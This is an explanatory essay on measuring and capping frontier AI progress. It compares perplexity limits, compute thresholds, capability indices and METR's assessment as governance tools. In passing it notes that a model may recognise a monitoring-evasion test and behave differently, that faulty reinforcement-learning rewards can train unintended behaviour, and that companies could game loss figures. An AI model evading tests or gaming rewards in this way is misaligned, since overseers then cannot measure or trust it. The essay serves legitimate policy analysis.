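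*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, arguing that lawmaking was too slow to keep up without it. In late 2026, however, two AI companies publicly disagreed about which number to use.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity over $n$ tokens is

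$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

This is the pretraining loss, and perplexity itself is $e^L$. Lower is better for both.

Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures are natural logarithms, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

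He suggested that companies agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is useful for this because it is one number, it doesn't saturate as quickly as most benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also predicted performance in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, where models with lower pretraining loss almost always did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

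OpenAI's published loss curve shows why timing matters. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

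The steep part covers less than a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but doubtful.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

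His examples compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index. The table combines figures from his article, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores and confidence intervals from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
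|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

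GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. On Epoch AI's index, the intervals for these pairs don't overlap. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain because the interval for 3.6 includes 130.

The two indices agree closely, but they are not independent. According to reference notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and took most of the roughly 300 models in it from Epoch AI's public data. The notes also say that scores on the two are not directly comparable, because little data connects Anthropic's internal results with the public ones.

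Longer answers may account for part of each gap, since Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. This makes little difference to someone setting a limit, because loss does not capture the effect of either longer answers or reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 to 152.0 over that period. A regulator who tracked only the loss would have seen almost no progress during the years in which reasoning models arrived.

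### How much progress would a cap leave?

Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal. A week later, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether estimated their size in open models, whose perplexity anyone can measure. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted

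$$\text{index} = a + bL + ct,$$

where $L$ is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in how models divide up text, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $c$ is the yearly rise in Epoch AI's index between models whose base models predict text equally well.

Progress at fixed perplexity was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the fixed-perplexity rate was 52% of theirs (35 to 75%). At those rates, a 20-point gain, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 18 months without a cap and about 35 months with one.

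Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he calls "far from given". Companies under a cap would also put more effort into everything the cap doesn't cover, which he can't measure with his data. He left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his hardware. Some variations, such as using models from only one company, changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within their error ranges.

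"At most" is a little too firm, because the fit describes how models improved while base models were also getting better. Later reinforcement learning may need those better base models to keep working, in which case a cap would slow progress by more than half. However, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that present base models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

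Ivanov's data helps answer one criticism of OpenAI's curve. Recent models train on more code, so a test made of code might exaggerate their progress. He measured perplexity on code, web text and a mixture of other sources, and the choice of text hardly affected his main estimate.

### How a company could distort its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make a model's loss look worse with almost no harm to the model. Suppose it alters the model to always give a fifth of its probability to nonsense tokens that never occur in real text. Every real token keeps 80% of its former probability, which adds $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22, to the loss. A loss of 0.76 becomes 0.98, about the same as GPT-3.5's. The model still ranks the real tokens in the same order, and the company can block the nonsense ones when it uses the model.

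An auditor would notice this quickly. Larsen and colleagues give a similarly crude example, a model that never writes the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity on ordinary text. They worry more about changes that could be either cheating or normal engineering, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. To tell the difference, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

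Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower loss, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose two models each make ten two-way choices. Model A gets nine right, giving the right answer a probability of 0.95 each time, and one wrong, giving the right answer only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.74. Model B gets seven right, giving the right answer 0.6 each time, and three wrong, giving it 0.4. Its average loss is 0.63, so it looks better, though it makes three times as many mistakes.

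A comparison of models from different companies must account for their tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer divides a document into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 800, and their models have losses of 0.80 and 0.95 per token. The second model predicted the document better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 760, compared with 800 for the first. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this kind of difference by converting every total to a common number of tokens.

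OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test set. The test set would have to stay secret, or companies could train on it. The third party would also need access to base models, which companies often don't release.

### Kaplan's alternative

The third objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Faulty rewards in an academic benchmark, like those in the electric-car simulations described earlier, spoil a comparison,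 but in a frontier model they can train the wrong behaviour.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could combine these measurements with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones.

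These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but it is harder to set limits with them. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring may fail if the model recognises the test. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged it, though they prefer other proposals. They argue that an incomplete limit is worse than none only if it crowds out a better one. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole those methods, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the pause. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic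 sees the same problem.

### Computation thresholds count operations, not results

Existing laws use a different measure, the number of arithmetic operations in training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. New York amended the act to bring it close to California's law.

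The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The count covers all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts rather than adjusting its weights. California's law mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't specify how to count those attempts.

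The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. It could therefore use a quarter as much computation as the original training on reinforcement learning, possibly with large effects, and stay below the threshold.

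These laws count an operation spent on reinforcement learning the same as any other. If Lambert's guess about o1 is right, the training after pretraining added only a few per cent to its total computation, yet o1 scored about 15 points above GPT-4o. The laws also leave out the computation a model uses to answer each question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that lawmakers were assuming progress came from larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to reasoning.

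In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face because they relied on this threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

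In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more computation. backslashN adds that if frontier models need so little computation, international agreements that rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters may miss dangerous training elsewhere.

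Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but legislators would have to keep lowering it if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling. If that computation halved every 16 months, as it once did for image recognition, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations four years from now would match one that needs $8 \times 10^{25}$ today.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can learn more if a company shows them its internal data. METR used such data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

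Readers can't check METR's work in the same way. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the full report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores but couldn't confirm it. Kaplan published the company's loss curve a month later.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A threshold based on expectations can give an earlier warning, but it leaves outsiders with even less to check.

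METR can also test public models without a company's help, but this is becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Six tests for a measure

A measure should track the ability that causes concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices carry out simulated steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates is direct evidence of the danger, unlike a game score or a count of operations.

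A measure should be comparable between companies and reported with its uncertainty. A legal limit of 152 on Epoch AI's index would have fallen inside the December 2025 confidence intervals of both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. A regulator would need a rule for such cases, perhaps one that applies the legal duty whenever the upper end of the interval is above the limit.

Testers should also do their best to draw out what a model can do. Changing the prompt moved Qwen's score by almost 20 points, so a careless test could make a capable model appear safely below a threshold. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* accounts for this with separate forecasts for low and high effort, where high effort means better tools, prompts and supporting software.

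The last two requirements are that companies can't easily game the measure and that outsiders can check it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set similar conditions for limits on research computation. Their definition of capabilities activities has to work even if companies relabel what they do, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

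| Test | Atari scores | Sample efficiency | Training computation | Pretraining loss | Broad indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the ability of concern | No | Weakly, mainly for robotics | No, it measures an input | Partly, but misses reinforcement learning | Partly, but a dangerous skill can vanish in the average |
| Comparable between companies | Only with the same games and settings | Only for the same task and score | Yes, if all count the same operations | Only with shared text and a tokenizer correction | Yes for a public index, no for private versions |
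| Stated uncertainty | More often than before, from few runs | Rarely | Rarely | Small test set in OpenAI's case | Yes for Epoch AI's |
| Best effort at drawing out ability | Depends on tuning | Depends on tuning | Not applicable | Prompts matter little, but hidden ability is possible | Depends on prompts, tools and answer length |
| Hard to game | No | No | Fairly, but efficient training gets under it | No, without auditors | Partly, since companies can train for the benchmarks |
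| Checkable by outsiders | Yes, with code and enough hardware | Yes, with code and enough hardware | Only with company records | Only with the base model and its training details | Yes for released models, no for internal ones |

Training computation is the only one of the five measures that a developer can plan before training starts, so regulators can still use it to decide which developers to examine. They should not use it to decide which developers are exempt, because a company can stay below a computation threshold and still advance the frontier. To decide exemptions, regulators need tests of the specific danger, run on the finished model and on internal models before the company uses them.
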